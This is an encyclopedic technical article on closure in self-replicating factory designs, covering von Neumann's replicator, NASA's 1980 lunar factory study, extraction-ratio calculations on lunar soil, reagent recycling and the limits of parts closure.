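# Closure in self-replicating factory studies and what it implies for machine industrial self-sufficiency

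## Self-copying machines from von Neumann to NASA's lunar factory

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that can build a working copy of itself. In *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems*, the NASA researchers Darbro and von Tiesenhausen defined a self-replicating system as an organisation of elements that produces exact replicas of itself, which go on to produce exact replicas of themselves. Closure is the share of a factory's needs for copying itself that it can meet from its own output and surroundings. Engineers developed the concept in studies of lunar factories, above all NASA's study in the summer of 1980. It is now also used to ask when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems with physical infrastructure could maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

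The underlying question is whether a set of machines can make all of itself. Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, an appendix to the NASA study, recalled a member of the agency's advisory council who thought the answer was easy: "a lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated", and since computer-controlled lathes were already on sale, somebody should program one to reproduce itself. The trouble lies in everything around the lathe. It cannot smelt its own steel or wind its own motor. It runs on somebody else's electricity, and "properly operated" stands for a machinist who knows what to do next. Each of these gaps corresponds to a kind of closure:

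- **Materials closure** is closure in chemical elements and feedstocks, measured against the soil or ore available. The usual yardstick is the extraction ratio, R, the mass of raw soil that the factory must process per unit mass of finished factory.
- **Parts closure** is the ability of a factory to make and assemble every component found in its own machines.
- **Energy closure** is the ability to generate, in usable form, the energy that running and copying the factory takes.
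- **Information closure** is the ability to direct, repair and adapt the whole process without outside instruction.

In *Feasibility*, the engineering part of the 1980 study's report, the NASA team listed matter, energy and information as the basic requirements and treated materials and parts as separate problems within matter. By the team's test, a factory has parts closure if it can fabricate every piece of every machine in it. Such a factory may still fail to copy itself, because it must also make enough of each piece and make it fast enough. The team called the speed requirement throughput closure, which a plant lacks if, for example, it can make only one electric motor a month when its copy needs two hundred.

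A vitamin part is a component that must come from outside because the factory cannot make it, or cannot make it economically. The team's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to manufacture. The team measured the total shortfall with the "Tukey Ratio", which is the mass of outside supplies per unit of time divided by the mass of all the inputs that replication takes. The ratio is zero at full closure. The seed is the initial set of machines from which a self-replicating factory grows. The replication time is the time a factory takes to produce its own mass in working machinery.

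A fully closed factory still takes in sunlight and soil, but it does not need anyone else to process them first. The team acknowledged that a machine cut off from outside energy and matter could not copy itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics.

### Von Neumann's kinematic replicator

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the NASA study's report, credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the first serious work on machine reproduction. He started from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living organisms make others as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Sceptics also raised an infinite regress. To build its copy, a machine needs a description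 of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on.

Von Neumann answered both points in lectures of 1948 and 1949, which reached print in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951) and, after his death, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He imagined a machine floating in a "sea" of loose parts, of perhaps eight kinds. Four handle signals: three are logic elements and one is a source of pulses. The rest are mechanical: a rigid girder, an organ that welds two parts together, an organ that cuts them apart, and a muscle that contracts when stimulated. The machine's instructions sit on a tape that is itself a chain of girders, with a side girder attached wherever the code has a one and nothing attached where it has a zero. Because the model deals with movement and contact, it goes by the name of the kinematic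 model. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe its cycle roughly like this:

1. The machine reads from the tape which part it needs, and catches a part from the sea.
2. It tests what it has caught. A signal element passes a pulse on and a girder does not, while a muscle gives itself away by contracting.
3. It throws a wrong part back and tries again. When it has the right one, it searches for the next in the same way and joins the two.
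4. It carries on down the tape until it has built a complete body, which as yet has no instructions.
5. It copies its own tape into the offspring. The last instruction on the tape switches the offspring on.

The logic underneath needs only three devices. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The constructor A takes φ(X) and builds X from the parts around it, using up the description as it goes. The copier B takes any description and turns it into two copies. The control C runs the other two in order: B duplicates φ(X), A builds X from one of the copies, and C ties the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose. All this works for any X, including the case where X is A + B + C. The machine

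(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

then produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), which is a copy of itself. Followed literally, the recipe leaves the parent without a description, since it has given the last one away. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that a copier that makes three copies instead of two leaves parent and offspring both able to reproduce.

The regress disappears because the description covers A, B and C but not itself. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy without interpreting. If the description also covers another machine, D, the system also makes D each time it copies itself. This makes the replicator useful, because D can be anything the parts allow. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, call such a machine a maker-replicator and trace the concept to von Neumann. A lunar factory that makes solar cells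 as well as more of itself would be one.

Von Neumann concluded that machines with more than some minimum number of parts can build others as complex as themselves or more so, while machines with fewer parts can build only simpler ones. He had no good estimate of this minimum, but guessed that it was in the millions for parts as simple as the ones he considered.

It is therefore logically possible for a machine to copy itself. The kinematic argument was informal, though, and according to Freitas and Merkle, nobody ever built the machine or fully designed it. For a rigorous treatment, von Neumann turned to an abstract grid of identical cells, each in one of 29 states. He left his manuscript on this model unfinished too, and Burks worked out how to complete it.

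What the model leaves out matters at least as much to anyone who wants to build a factory. Freitas and Gilbreath object that the machine is supplied with all the parts it needs, and that these parts are already complex. Von Neumann acknowledged that by taking the parts as given he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He also warned that if the chosen parts do enough of the job themselves, the whole problem is defined away. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. It reproduces in a sense, but its closure is almost zero because its surroundings supply nearly everything.

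Von Neumann also left energy out of his first design. He thought he might later add a battery as another elementary part, in which case energy too would have been supplied to the machine rather than produced by it. A, B and C also include no organ for repair, and the kinematic replicator has no engineer to fix it. By von Neumann's own account, a random change to a single element in any of them will usually stop the machine from reproducing. He had pointed out in an earlier lecture that organisms keep working through errors by blocking off or bypassing whatever has failed, whereas the computers of his day stopped at the first fault and needed an engineer to repair them.

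### Moore's artificial plants

In the *Scientific American* article *Artificial Living Plants*, Moore (1956) proposed a machine that would copy itself from air, water and soil instead of from parts in a stock room. People would harvest it for the materials it had extracted, much as they harvest cotton. The first model would stand on a seashore, which offers a wide range of raw materials. Air supplies nitrogen, oxygen and argon. Sea water supplies hydrogen, chlorine, sodium, magnesium and several other elements, and the beach supplies silicon and possibly aluminium and iron. A solar battery or a steam engine heated by the sun would provide power. The machine would refine these materials, form them into wires, gears, relays, pipes and tanks, and assemble these parts into another machine.

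Moore thought that von Neumann had solved the logic and that enough time and money would solve the electrical and mechanical engineering. He considered chemistry the hard part, which might have to wait for advances over the technology of the 1950s. The machine needs a conductor, an insulator and a magnetic material for its electrical parts. It also needs vessels that can survive the processes that make these materials, such as a furnace lining or a tank that resists sulphuric acid. Each added material requires a process, and each process requires equipment that the machine must also be able to build. Moore therefore wanted to use as few materials as possible, and he would accept inefficient processes if they kept the machine simple. This was an early statement of the materials problem, and the NASA team reached much the same remedy 24 years later.

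He compared designs by how long a population of the machines would take to double, after allowing for those that broke down or were destroyed by storms and earthquakes. A doubling time of six months or a year would make the plants a great success, but they would be a poor investment if they doubled no faster than money at compound interest. The article is a proposal rather than a design, since it gives no parts list or masses.

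### The 1980 summer study

The NASA study grew out of concern about the cost of large space projects. Freitas and Merkle describe its origins partly from firsthand knowledge, since Robert Freitas took part in the study and edited its report. In June 1979 a NASA workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, found most such projects impractical because they required carrying finished machinery up from Earth. One of its working groups considered how to produce a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. The group estimated that this would take 6,000 years if the equipment made only cells, but less than 20 if it first made more equipment. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, took up the idea in a speech in San Francisco that September, and the agency decided to fund a study of advanced automation for the following summer.

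NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE) sponsored the study, which ran from 23 June to 29 August 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California. It had 65 participants, took about 10,000 hours of work and cost less than a million dollars. Self-replication was not on the original programme. According to Freitas and Merkle, the organisers had informally agreed to avoid the topic because it was so controversial, but Frosch came in the third week and insisted that somebody address it. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen then left the space materials group to form a Replicating Systems Concepts Team. Later writers rely heavily on this small effort. The team had about seven weeks, though three of its four members had already published on replicating systems.

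In Freitas and Gilbreath's volume, the practical case for a factory that copies itself starts from the expense and danger of keeping workers on the Moon. An automated factory avoids most of both, but construction crews have to return when it exhausts the local minerals, wears out or becomes obsolete. A factory that can build its own successor would largely remove the need for crews to return, and its output would grow over time instead of staying constant.

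### Two designs for the Moon

The team produced two designs. In the first, called unit replication, a factory of fixed size builds complete, separate copies of itself. In the second, called unit growth, a single factory enlarges itself from a small seed.

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, worked out the unit-replication design at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. A materials processing plant digs up soil and turns it into standard feedstock such as bars, sheets, ingots and castings. A parts production plant turns the feedstock into components. Some components go to a production facility that assembles goods for export, and the rest go to the "universal constructor", which uses them to build the next factory. The universal constructor has a stationary part, which houses the master control system, and mobile parts that travel to the new site to build. It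 controls each new factory until it has copied the control functions and transferred them to that factory. The design is an industrial version of von Neumann's scheme, with A, B and C spread over a building site and two more plants supplying the parts that his machine took from the "sea".

Depots between the stages hold stocks of materials and parts, so a breakdown in one plant does not immediately stop the others. Solar cells would supply the power because a nuclear plant would be too massive and too hard to copy. In one layout, each factory builds three replicas at the same time and then switches entirely to making goods. After three generations, the field holds 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. The limit of three keeps the site from running out of room and materials.

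The growing factory was mainly Freitas's work. Freitas and Zachary (1981) presented it at a conference on space manufacturing the year after the study. Its 100-ton seed unfolds on the lunar surface into a disc 120 metres across, which then expands outwards. The disc shape keeps transport distances within the factory short. The team estimated the mass of each subsystem as follows; the assembly figure is the sum of four of the team's entries.

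| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio beacons that tell mobile robots where they are | 1,000 |
| Paving robots | Melt levelled soil into basalt slabs for the factory floor | 12,000 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul, level and fill | 4,400 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes process chemicals | 15,300–76,400 |
| Fabrication, without electronics | Casts and machines parts | 137–20,000 |
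| Assembly | Stores, joins, inspects, installs and repairs | 6,083–7,150 |
| Computer | Runs the whole factory | 2,200 |
| Solar canopy | Generates electricity | 22,000 |
| Team's total | | 63,100–145,600 |

Production starts with the mining robots, which resemble front loaders. They strip soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory, haul it to hoppers at the factory's edge and return the waste to the inner side of the pit, where it becomes ground for later expansion. The chemical processing sectors use electric fields to separate the soil into minerals, then leach the minerals with hydrofluoric acid to recover metals, nonmetals, gases and heat-resistant materials.

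In the fabrication sectors, a casting robot makes moulds, furnaces melt basalt and metals, and automatic machines cast the parts. Lasers finish parts that need a complicated shape or a very close fit. The output includes aluminium, magnesium, iron and steel parts, wire and cast basalt, along with electronics from a separate line. Finished parts go into a warehouse. Assembly robots take parts from the warehouse to build subassemblies, which they also inspect. Mobile robots then carry the subassemblies to the rim of the disc to build new machinery, or to wherever repairs are needed.

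A central computer at the hub, partly buried to shield it from radiation, controls a hierarchy of smaller computers in the sectors. A solar canopy covers the whole factory. This roof of photovoltaic cells, held three or four metres up by a light web of wires and beams, supplies all the electricity and expands with the floor. Each half of the disc has its own chemical, fabrication and assembly sectors, which must grow at the same relative rate for the disc to expand evenly.

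After landing, mobile robots put up a temporary solar array, set out the first three beacons and level the site. Five paving robots then need a full working year to lay the floor, while the other robots install the computer, the canopy and the production sectors on finished slabs. The growth calculations therefore include a year of setup before copying begins.

### Why 100 tons

The team chose the 100-ton figure rather than deriving it from the design, and gave its reasons in *Feasibility*. NASA could imagine landing that mass, which was very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions. It was also near the minimum below which the equipment no longer scales down in proportion. The smallest acid-leaching plant that would still scale normally has a mass of about 1,000 kg, and the seed already uses two plants of 1,250 kg each, so a much lighter seed would need a different factory. The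 figure also fell within the range of earlier estimates. Freitas had argued for a 433-ton seed on an interstellar probe, while a group around the physicist Gerard O'Neill had estimated 15 to 107 tons for partly self-replicating lunar factories. Frosch had been using 100 tons in public before the study began. The team added that a definite number helps people picture an unfamiliar idea.

The team chose a replication time of one year for similar reasons. It then asked whether a seed that makes 100 tons of its own components in a year could itself have a mass of about 100 tons. The subsystem estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tons, so the team called feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated".

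That is a weak test, because the range is wide enough that it would have been hard to miss. The entry for fabrication, the part of the factory on which parts closure most depends, varies by a factor of almost 150. The lower total also adds up only without the 3,000 kg that the team listed in brackets for making electronics. The team itself described the seed as a proof of principle and its figures as "only crude estimates" of what would have to become a very exacting design. The figures for power, data and raw materials deserve the same caution, including the well-known result that such a factory would have to process 45 kg of lunar soil for each kilogram of itself.

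### Four phases of demonstration

The team wanted engineers to confront the practical difficulties, and it proposed a four-phase programme. Each phase allows less help than the previous one, or requires more with the same help.

- **Phase A.** A robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then build another in exactly the same way. The team called this repetition the Fertility Test, because it shows that the parent has passed on the ability to copy and not merely the shape.
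- **Phase B.** The robot receives additional kinds of parts and must assemble useful products as well as more robots.
- **Phase C.** The supply of parts ends. The system gets only industrial feedstock, such as metal ingots, bars and sheets, and must make every part from it.
- **Phase D.** The supply of feedstock ends too. The system gets only minerals, ores and soils as they occur in nature, and must extract every element and prepare every alloy and process chemical it uses.

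Phase A is von Neumann's machine with a parts rack in place of the sea, and Moore's seashore plant belongs in Phase D. The largest qualitative change comes between Phases B and C. The robot needs fabrication machines to make parts, and it must also be able to build those machines, so they must be able to make their own components. This is the problem of parts closure. Phase D poses the same problem one stage earlier in production, with furnaces and chemical plant, and adds materials closure. The team expected Phase D to be the hardest.

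Freitas and Merkle describe the team's plan in three stages, which cover part of the range between Phases A and C. The robot first works with circuit boards and whole joints, then with single chips, motors and gears, and finally builds the machines that make these parts. People would run the resulting factory by remote control before anyone tried to make it autonomous. The phases have one gap as a scale for judging replicators, which is that they specify what matter the system may receive but set no condition on power. A demonstration on Earth could therefore presumably reach Phase D on mains power.

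NASA did not carry out the programme. Frosch left the agency when the administration changed in 1981, and according to Freitas and Merkle, the incoming leadership chose not to fund the programme. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a proposal for a further study of replicating systems and methods for achieving closure, but nothing seems to have come of it.

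## Materials closure and the cost of the last elements

In Phase D of the NASA team's programme, a factory would have only raw soil to work with. The team calculated that it would have to process 45 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. The calculation, which appears in *Feasibility* and in Freitas and Zachary's conference paper, also shows how much a single scarce element can increase the amount of soil needed.

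### The extraction ratio

Materials closure depends on both the factory's composition and the soil's, so a design that is fully closed on one soil may not be on another. The team built up the extraction ratio R from a separate ratio for each element n. R_n is the mass of raw soil that the factory must process to get the amount of element n contained in one unit mass of finished factory:

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

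Here O_n is the element's share of the factory's mass, I_n is its share of the soil's mass, and E_n is the extraction efficiency, the fraction of the element in the soil that the chemical plant recovers. A kilogram of soil yields E_n × I_n kilograms of the element, and a kilogram of factory needs O_n kilograms, so dividing O_n by E_n × I_n gives R_n, the kilograms of soil required per kilogram of factory. An R_n of 10 means that the factory must process ten times its own mass in soil, either because the element is rare in the soil or because the factory uses a lot of it.

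R_n can be less than 1 for a single element, but R for the whole factory cannot, since a kilogram of machinery requires at least a kilogram of soil. The same comparison works for replicators that assemble themselves from ready-made parts. If a part makes up 1% of the surroundings but 10% of the replicator, Freitas and Merkle put its "substrate sufficiency" at 10%, which corresponds to an extraction ratio of 10 with no losses.

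The plant's processing method determines how the separate ratios combine into R. In serial processing, the plant puts each batch of soil through successive extraction steps until it has recovered every element it needs. R then equals the highest ratio, because the soil dug for that element already contains enough of all the others. In parallel processing, the plant recovers only one element from each batch and discards the rest, so R is the sum of the ratios. The team expected serial processing to dominate in a lunar factory and used the highest ratio as R throughout.

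The team also calculated how closed the factory would be if it processed less soil than full closure requires. At a chosen R, an element contributes its full share O_n to closure if R is at least R_n, and otherwise contributes O_n × R/R_n. Total closure C is the sum of these contributions:

C(R) = Σ min(O_n, O_n × R/R_n)

Since O_n/R_n equals E_n × I_n, the second term is the mass of the element that R kilograms of soil yield. For each element, the formula takes the smaller of the mass the factory needs and the mass it has obtained. Closure rises quickly at first, while every element is still adding to it. Common elements stop adding once the factory has enough of them. In the end only the rarest element still contributes, perhaps a few milligrams per kilogram of soil.

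### A toy factory on lunar soil

Suppose that a factory is 60% iron, 20% aluminium, 19% silicon and 1% copper, with the copper in its wires and motor windings. It stands on one of the lunar maria, the dark plains of solidified lava. The team's average figures for maria soil include 13.2% iron, 6.8% aluminium, 20.4% silicon and 14.4 parts per million of copper. With the team's extraction efficiency of 0.93, the ratios are:

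- iron: 0.60 / (0.93 × 0.132) = 4.89
- aluminium: 0.20 / (0.93 × 0.068) = 3.16
- silicon: 0.19 / (0.93 × 0.204) = 1.00
- copper: 0.01 / (0.93 × 0.0000144) = 747

The table shows how much of each element the factory obtains as R increases, as a percentage of the finished factory's mass.

| R | Iron | Aluminium | Silicon | Copper | Total closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 0.001 | 37.6% |
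| 3 | 36.8 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.004 | 74.8% |
| 5 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 0.007 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 0.07 | 99.1% |
| 375 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 747 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

For a 100-ton factory, the first 99 tons of material require about 490 tons of soil. The last ton, all copper, raises the total to about 74,700 tons. Parallel processing would raise R only from 747 to 756, because copper accounts for almost all of the sum.

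At 99% closure, the missing 1% is all the wiring in the factory, and the motors cannot run without it. Closure is measured by mass, so it does not show how essential each element is.

Replacing the copper with aluminium raises the aluminium share to 21% and its ratio to 3.32. Iron now has the highest ratio, so the factory reaches full closure at R = 4.89. Changing 1% of the factory's mass has reduced the digging by a factor of about 150. The motors become bulkier, because an aluminium wire must be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current with the same losses, but this drawback seems clearly smaller than having to dig 74,000 tons of soil.

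### Results for three compositions

The team applied the method to three estimates of what a self-replicating factory might contain. The first was its own design for the lunar factory. The second was "demandite", an imaginary substance with the average composition of the non-renewable materials people use. The team used a version that excluded fuels and was based on American consumption in 1968. The third came from Freitas's earlier study of a self-reproducing interstellar probe, and was based on the materials consumed by the United States, "the world's largest factory", between 1972 and 1976. The last column of the table is calculated from R.

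| Composition | Elements | R at full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 tons |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 tons |
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 tons |

In all three cases, closure passes 90% at an R between 2 and 14. Even the 84-element composition is mostly common elements by mass, and the soil supplies these early. According to *Feasibility*, going from there to full closure takes one to three orders of magnitude more soil. A draft of Freitas and Zachary's paper gives a range of one to four orders, but the team's own numbers don't support four, since 2,984 divided by 2 is only about 1,500.

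The team concluded that it may well be more economical to settle for 90–95% closure and import the other 5–10% from Earth. It also concluded that where full closure is necessary or desirable, the designers must build the factory, as far as possible, from elements that are abundant in the soil and easy to extract. In the toy factory, the owner can either ship in a ton of copper for each copy or wire the factory with aluminium. The team also called these imported elements "vitamins", which can be confused with a different measure, the 4–10% of parts that earlier studies of space manufacturing left for import.

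The second conclusion had already shaped the lunar factory. Freitas and Merkle stress that full materials closure was a design goal, which the team met by dropping exotic elements. Comparing 45 with 2,984 therefore means comparing a factory designed to suit its soil with an economy that nobody designed for that purpose. The American figures also cover everything the country consumed, presumably including much that no factory needs to copy itself. They do not show that a versatile factory must have an R in the thousands.

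### How the team arrived at 18 elements

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the NASA report's appendix on the factory's chemistry, explains how the team drew up the list. It began with the materials that go into the machines themselves, such as structural metals, heat-resistant linings, magnetic iron and the pure silicon, aluminium, phosphorus and boron for electronics. It then added whatever chemicals were necessary to produce those materials, checked whether the factory could make the added chemicals too, and repeated the process until nothing new appeared. The final list has 18 elements:

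- **Metals:** iron, aluminium, magnesium, titanium, manganese, chromium, calcium and sodium.
- **Other elements:** silicon, oxygen, carbon, phosphorus, boron, fluorine, hydrogen, nitrogen, sulphur and chlorine.

The list omits copper, nickel, zinc, tin, tungsten and all the precious metals. To do without them, the team had to find substitutes in the chemical plant as well as in the machines. Industry makes sulphuric acid with a catalyst of platinum or vanadium pentoxide, both rare on the Moon, but iron oxide or powdered ceramic also works to some degree. Nitric acid was harder because the usual process also depends on platinum. The team chose to pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, a method known since the eighteenth century that converts at most 2.5% of the gas. Industry on Earth rejects this method because it wastes so much energy. Removing platinum from the list thus lowers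 the extraction ratio but increases electricity use, which R does not measure.

The appendix describes the alternative as a factory that produces all 84 elements and takes 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. This estimate appears to be looser than the extraction ratios. The ratio for 84 elements is about 66 times the ratio for 18, so a plant that copies itself in one year with 18 elements would need about 66 years with 84 if it handled soil at the same rate. By either estimate, producing all 84 elements makes replication too slow to be practical.

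### Weak points in the calculation

The team used an efficiency of 93% for every element "for simplicity". It cited two earlier studies for the figure, one of which, going by its title, covered aluminium, titanium, iron, magnesium and oxygen, all abundant in lunar soil. The assumption is much less plausible for trace elements, which determine R. In the toy factory, an efficiency of 10% for copper would raise R from 747 to about 6,900, whereas the same drop for silicon would raise silicon's ratio only to about 9. The figures of 1,631 and 2,984 are best read as lower limits because they are based on a plant recovering 93% of metals such as gold, which makes up less than three parts per billion of the soil.

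The formula does not account for differences in chemical form, which matter even for a common element such as iron. About 5% of the iron in lunar soil is free metal, which the factory could pick out with magnets. The rest is in minerals that the factory has to break down chemically. If the toy factory used only the free iron, which is 0.5% of the soil, its ratio for iron would rise from 4.89 to about 129.

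Serial processing is another favourable assumption. Each extraction step changes the soil, and the next step has to work on what remains. If the lunar factory had to use a fresh batch for every element, R would be between 45 and 810 (18 times 45), depending on how many of the 18 elements have high ratios.

The method may be too pessimistic in using average soil, since a factory could choose a richer site. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) gives 180 parts per million of neodymium and 65 of dysprosium for the Moon's KREEP deposits, which are rich in potassium, rare earth elements and phosphorus. The team's averages for maria soil are 38 and 15, so mining KREEP would reduce the ratios for these two metals by a factor of more than four, though both would still be scarce. *Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy* (2024) describes the Moon's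 rare earths as too dilute to justify industrial mining and suggests that microbes might extract them instead. Knowledge of lunar ores is also limited, since it comes from orbital mapping and samples from a handful of landing sites.

The factory needs boron, one of the 18 listed elements, for electronics, but the team's table of typical lunar minerals includes no source of it. According to the appendix, boron may accompany phosphate minerals or lie near ancient volcanic vents, but nobody can specify the extraction process until the deposits are better known. The claim of full closure depends on finding boron and a way to extract it.

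The list also doesn't show whether the factory can make its parts. A plant may produce sufficiently pure silicon, aluminium, phosphorus and boron and still be unable to make a computer chip from them. Even for the chemistry, the team spoke only of showing that closure was plausible, and said that a rigorous demonstration would have to trace every chemical process and the exact composition of every machine in the factory.

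### Reagents have to come back

O_n covers only what ends up in the finished factory. Chemical plants also use acids, solvents and salts that are not supposed to end up in the product, and some of each escapes with the waste. If L_n is the mass of element n lost in this way per unit mass of factory, the formula should read

R_n = (O_n + L_n) / (E_n × I_n)

A plant on Earth can buy more acid, but the lunar factory would have to make it from some of the scarcest elements in the soil. At R = 45, each 100-ton copy has 4,500 tons of soil to draw on, which at 93% efficiency yields about 730 kg of fluorine, 435 kg of carbon, 230 kg of hydrogen, 107 kg of chlorine and 20 kg of boron. The hydrogen would make about two tons of water if the factory used it for nothing else. These amounts must cover all the water, acid, plastic and carbon steel in the new factory, plus everything the process loses.

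Fluorine is the hardest case because the design dissolves soil in hydrofluoric acid, which turns silicon into silicon tetrafluoride, a gas with four fluorine atoms per silicon atom. For a kilogram of maria soil this takes about 550 g of fluorine, not counting what the metals bind, while the soil contains less than 0.2 g. Suppose that for each kilogram of new factory, the plant leaches only 5 of 45 kg of soil, roughly what the toy factory needed for its common metals. This uses nearly 2.8 kg of fluorine, while all 45 kg of soil yield about 7 g. The plant would have to recover more than 99.7% of its fluorine just to keep its stock constant, and it also has to accumulate a second stock for the copy.

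The team knew that the factory had to recycle its reagents. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* describes how the factory would return the sodium that strips fluorine from the metals to the start of the process, roast calcium sulphate with carbon to recover the sulphur, and electrolyse salt to recover sodium and chlorine. The acid attacks ordinary pipes and tanks, so the appendix proposes special carbon steels, which form a protective layer of iron fluoride, or linings of wax or plastic. Both options use up some of the factory's small supply of carbon.

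### Ellery's lunar industrial ecology

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, has worked on the materials problem for much of the past decade. His *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts from a short list of materials that are available on the Moon and that a designer may use. He calls this list demandite, a word the NASA team used for what an economy consumes. He then works out the chemistry to extract those materials and the 3D-printing methods to shape them. The 2025 paper describes the scheme while considering what traces an alien self-replicating probe might have left in the solar system. The probe is speculative, but the chemistry would work equally well for a human-built factory.

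Ellery replaces hydrofluoric acid with hydrochloric acid and refines most of the metals by a single method, the electrolysis of their oxides in molten calcium chloride. Aluminium from anorthite, the main mineral of the lunar highlands, shows how the reagents circulate:

1. Hydrochloric acid dissolves the anorthite and leaves silica, calcium chloride and hydrated aluminium chloride.
2. Heating the aluminium chloride to 100 °C gives aluminium hydroxide and releases hydrochloric acid for reuse.
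3. Heating the hydroxide to 400 °C gives alumina, the oxide of aluminium.
4. Electrolysis in molten calcium chloride turns the alumina into metal.

In Ellery's equation, three quarters of the chlorine comes back as acid in the second step. The other quarter stays in the calcium chloride, which the plant can use as its molten salt. Once the plant has enough salt, it must recover this chlorine too. Ellery cites a reaction with water that does this, but it requires 380–500 °C and 230 to 580 times atmospheric pressure, so the last quarter of the chlorine, like the last percent of the elements, is much harder to obtain than the rest.

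His substitutions go further than the toy factory's. Aluminium serves for wiring, mirrors, radiators and structural parts, and an aluminium-silicon alloy serves for tools. Silicone replaces hydrocarbon-based plastics. Porcelain fittings made from processed rock can insulate wiring that has no plastic insulation, as in old houses.

Ellery states that adding asteroid material to lunar resources makes full closure possible; he does not claim that the Moon alone is enough. The asteroid material would be found on the surface as nickel-iron meteorites or brought to a soft landing. The metal supplies nickel, cobalt and tungsten, while asteroids of another type supply carbon. The effect on R can be seen with nickel. Lunar soil contains 169 parts per million of nickel, so a factory that is 1% nickel would need about 64 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. It could get the same nickel from about 0.2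 kg of metal containing 5% nickel. Carbon monoxide separates the metals by combining with nickel at 55 °C and normal pressure, and with cobalt and iron at higher temperatures and pressures. Reversing the reaction leaves pure metal and releases the carbon monoxide for reuse.

The scheme clearly improves on the 1980 chemistry by avoiding the need to circulate large amounts of fluorine. It is less certain whether the scheme closes. Ellery writes that it recycles all reagents, but he also writes "almost all waste" and labels the flow sheet "near-closed loop". The flow sheet lists reactions without quantities, so it does not show how much chlorine or carbon the factory loses in making each copy. Maria soil contains only 26 parts per million of chlorine, so even small chlorine losses would matter.

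### Ores and scrap on Earth

Geological processes on Earth have already done much of the concentrating that a lunar factory would have to do itself. We can use the toy factory to show the difference by assuming that each element comes from its own ore, at a grade within the range mined today, and that the efficiency stays at 93%.

| Element | Source | Grade | Ore per kg of factory |
|---|---|---|---|
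| Iron | Iron ore | 60% | 1.08 kg |
| Aluminium | Bauxite | 25% | 0.86 kg |
| Silicon | Quartz | 45% | 0.45 kg |
| Copper | Copper ore | 0.5% | 2.15 kg |
| Total | | | 4.54 kg |

The separate figures must be added together, as in parallel processing, because each ore comes from a different place. The total is still lower than the 5 kg of lunar soil that the factory needed for 99% closure, even though it includes the copper. Replacing copper with aluminium would save about 2 kg per kilogram of factory instead of 742 kg. A factory on Earth can therefore use many more elements, and the team's advice to use as few as possible matters much less. Reagents are also less of a constraint, since air and sea water supply many of their elements, as in Moore's seashore plant.

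These savings depend on access to deposits that may be thousands of kilometres apart. The extraction ratio measures kilograms of ore and excludes the ships, railways and mines that a self-sufficient factory must also have and copy. Some elements have hardly any ores of their own and require serial processing. Gallium, for example, comes mostly from plants that refine bauxite into alumina, so a factory that needs gallium needs an aluminium industry first. Ore grades also change, and the ratio for copper doubles each time the grade halves. Freitas and Gilbreath gave the gradual depletion of accessible high-grade ores as one reason for going to the Moon.

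Scrap is richer than any ore. If the toy factory could take its iron, aluminium, silicon and copper from sorted scrap, R would be about 1.08, close to the theoretical minimum. Mixed scrap is harder to use because copper that gets into molten steel is very difficult to remove. The bigger limitation is that scrap comes only from metal that industry has already mined and refined. A factory that keeps doubling would eventually use up the scrap within its reach and then need ore for almost all further growth.

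## Parts closure: whether a factory can make all its own components

A factory may have every chemical element it needs and still be unable to make a gearbox out of them. To test for parts closure, an engineer would list every piece of every machine in the factory, down to the screws, washers and springs. If a lathe cuts shafts for pumps, the list includes the lathe's parts as well as the pumps' parts, and also the parts of whatever machine ground the lathe's bed. The list can grow as the engineer works through it, and closure depends on whether it eventually stops growing.

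### When the list of parts ends

Freitas and Gilbreath give a criterion based on an average. Let m be the average number of new kinds of part that the factory must add in order to make one kind already on its list. If the list starts with N kinds, the equipment for making them adds mN new kinds, the equipment for making those adds m²N, and so on:

N × (1 + m + m² + m³ + …)

If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the factory can never make all its own parts. If m is below 1, the list ends at N / (1 − m) kinds. The table shows how a list of 1,000 kinds grows for different values of m.

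| m | Kinds after ten rounds | Kinds in the finished list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 6,862 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 10,466 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | no end |

Both 0.9 and 0.99 pass the test, but 0.99 gives a list ten times as long. It is also hard to tell from the early rounds whether a list will end, because after ten rounds the list that will end at 100,000 is only 5% shorter than the one that will never end.

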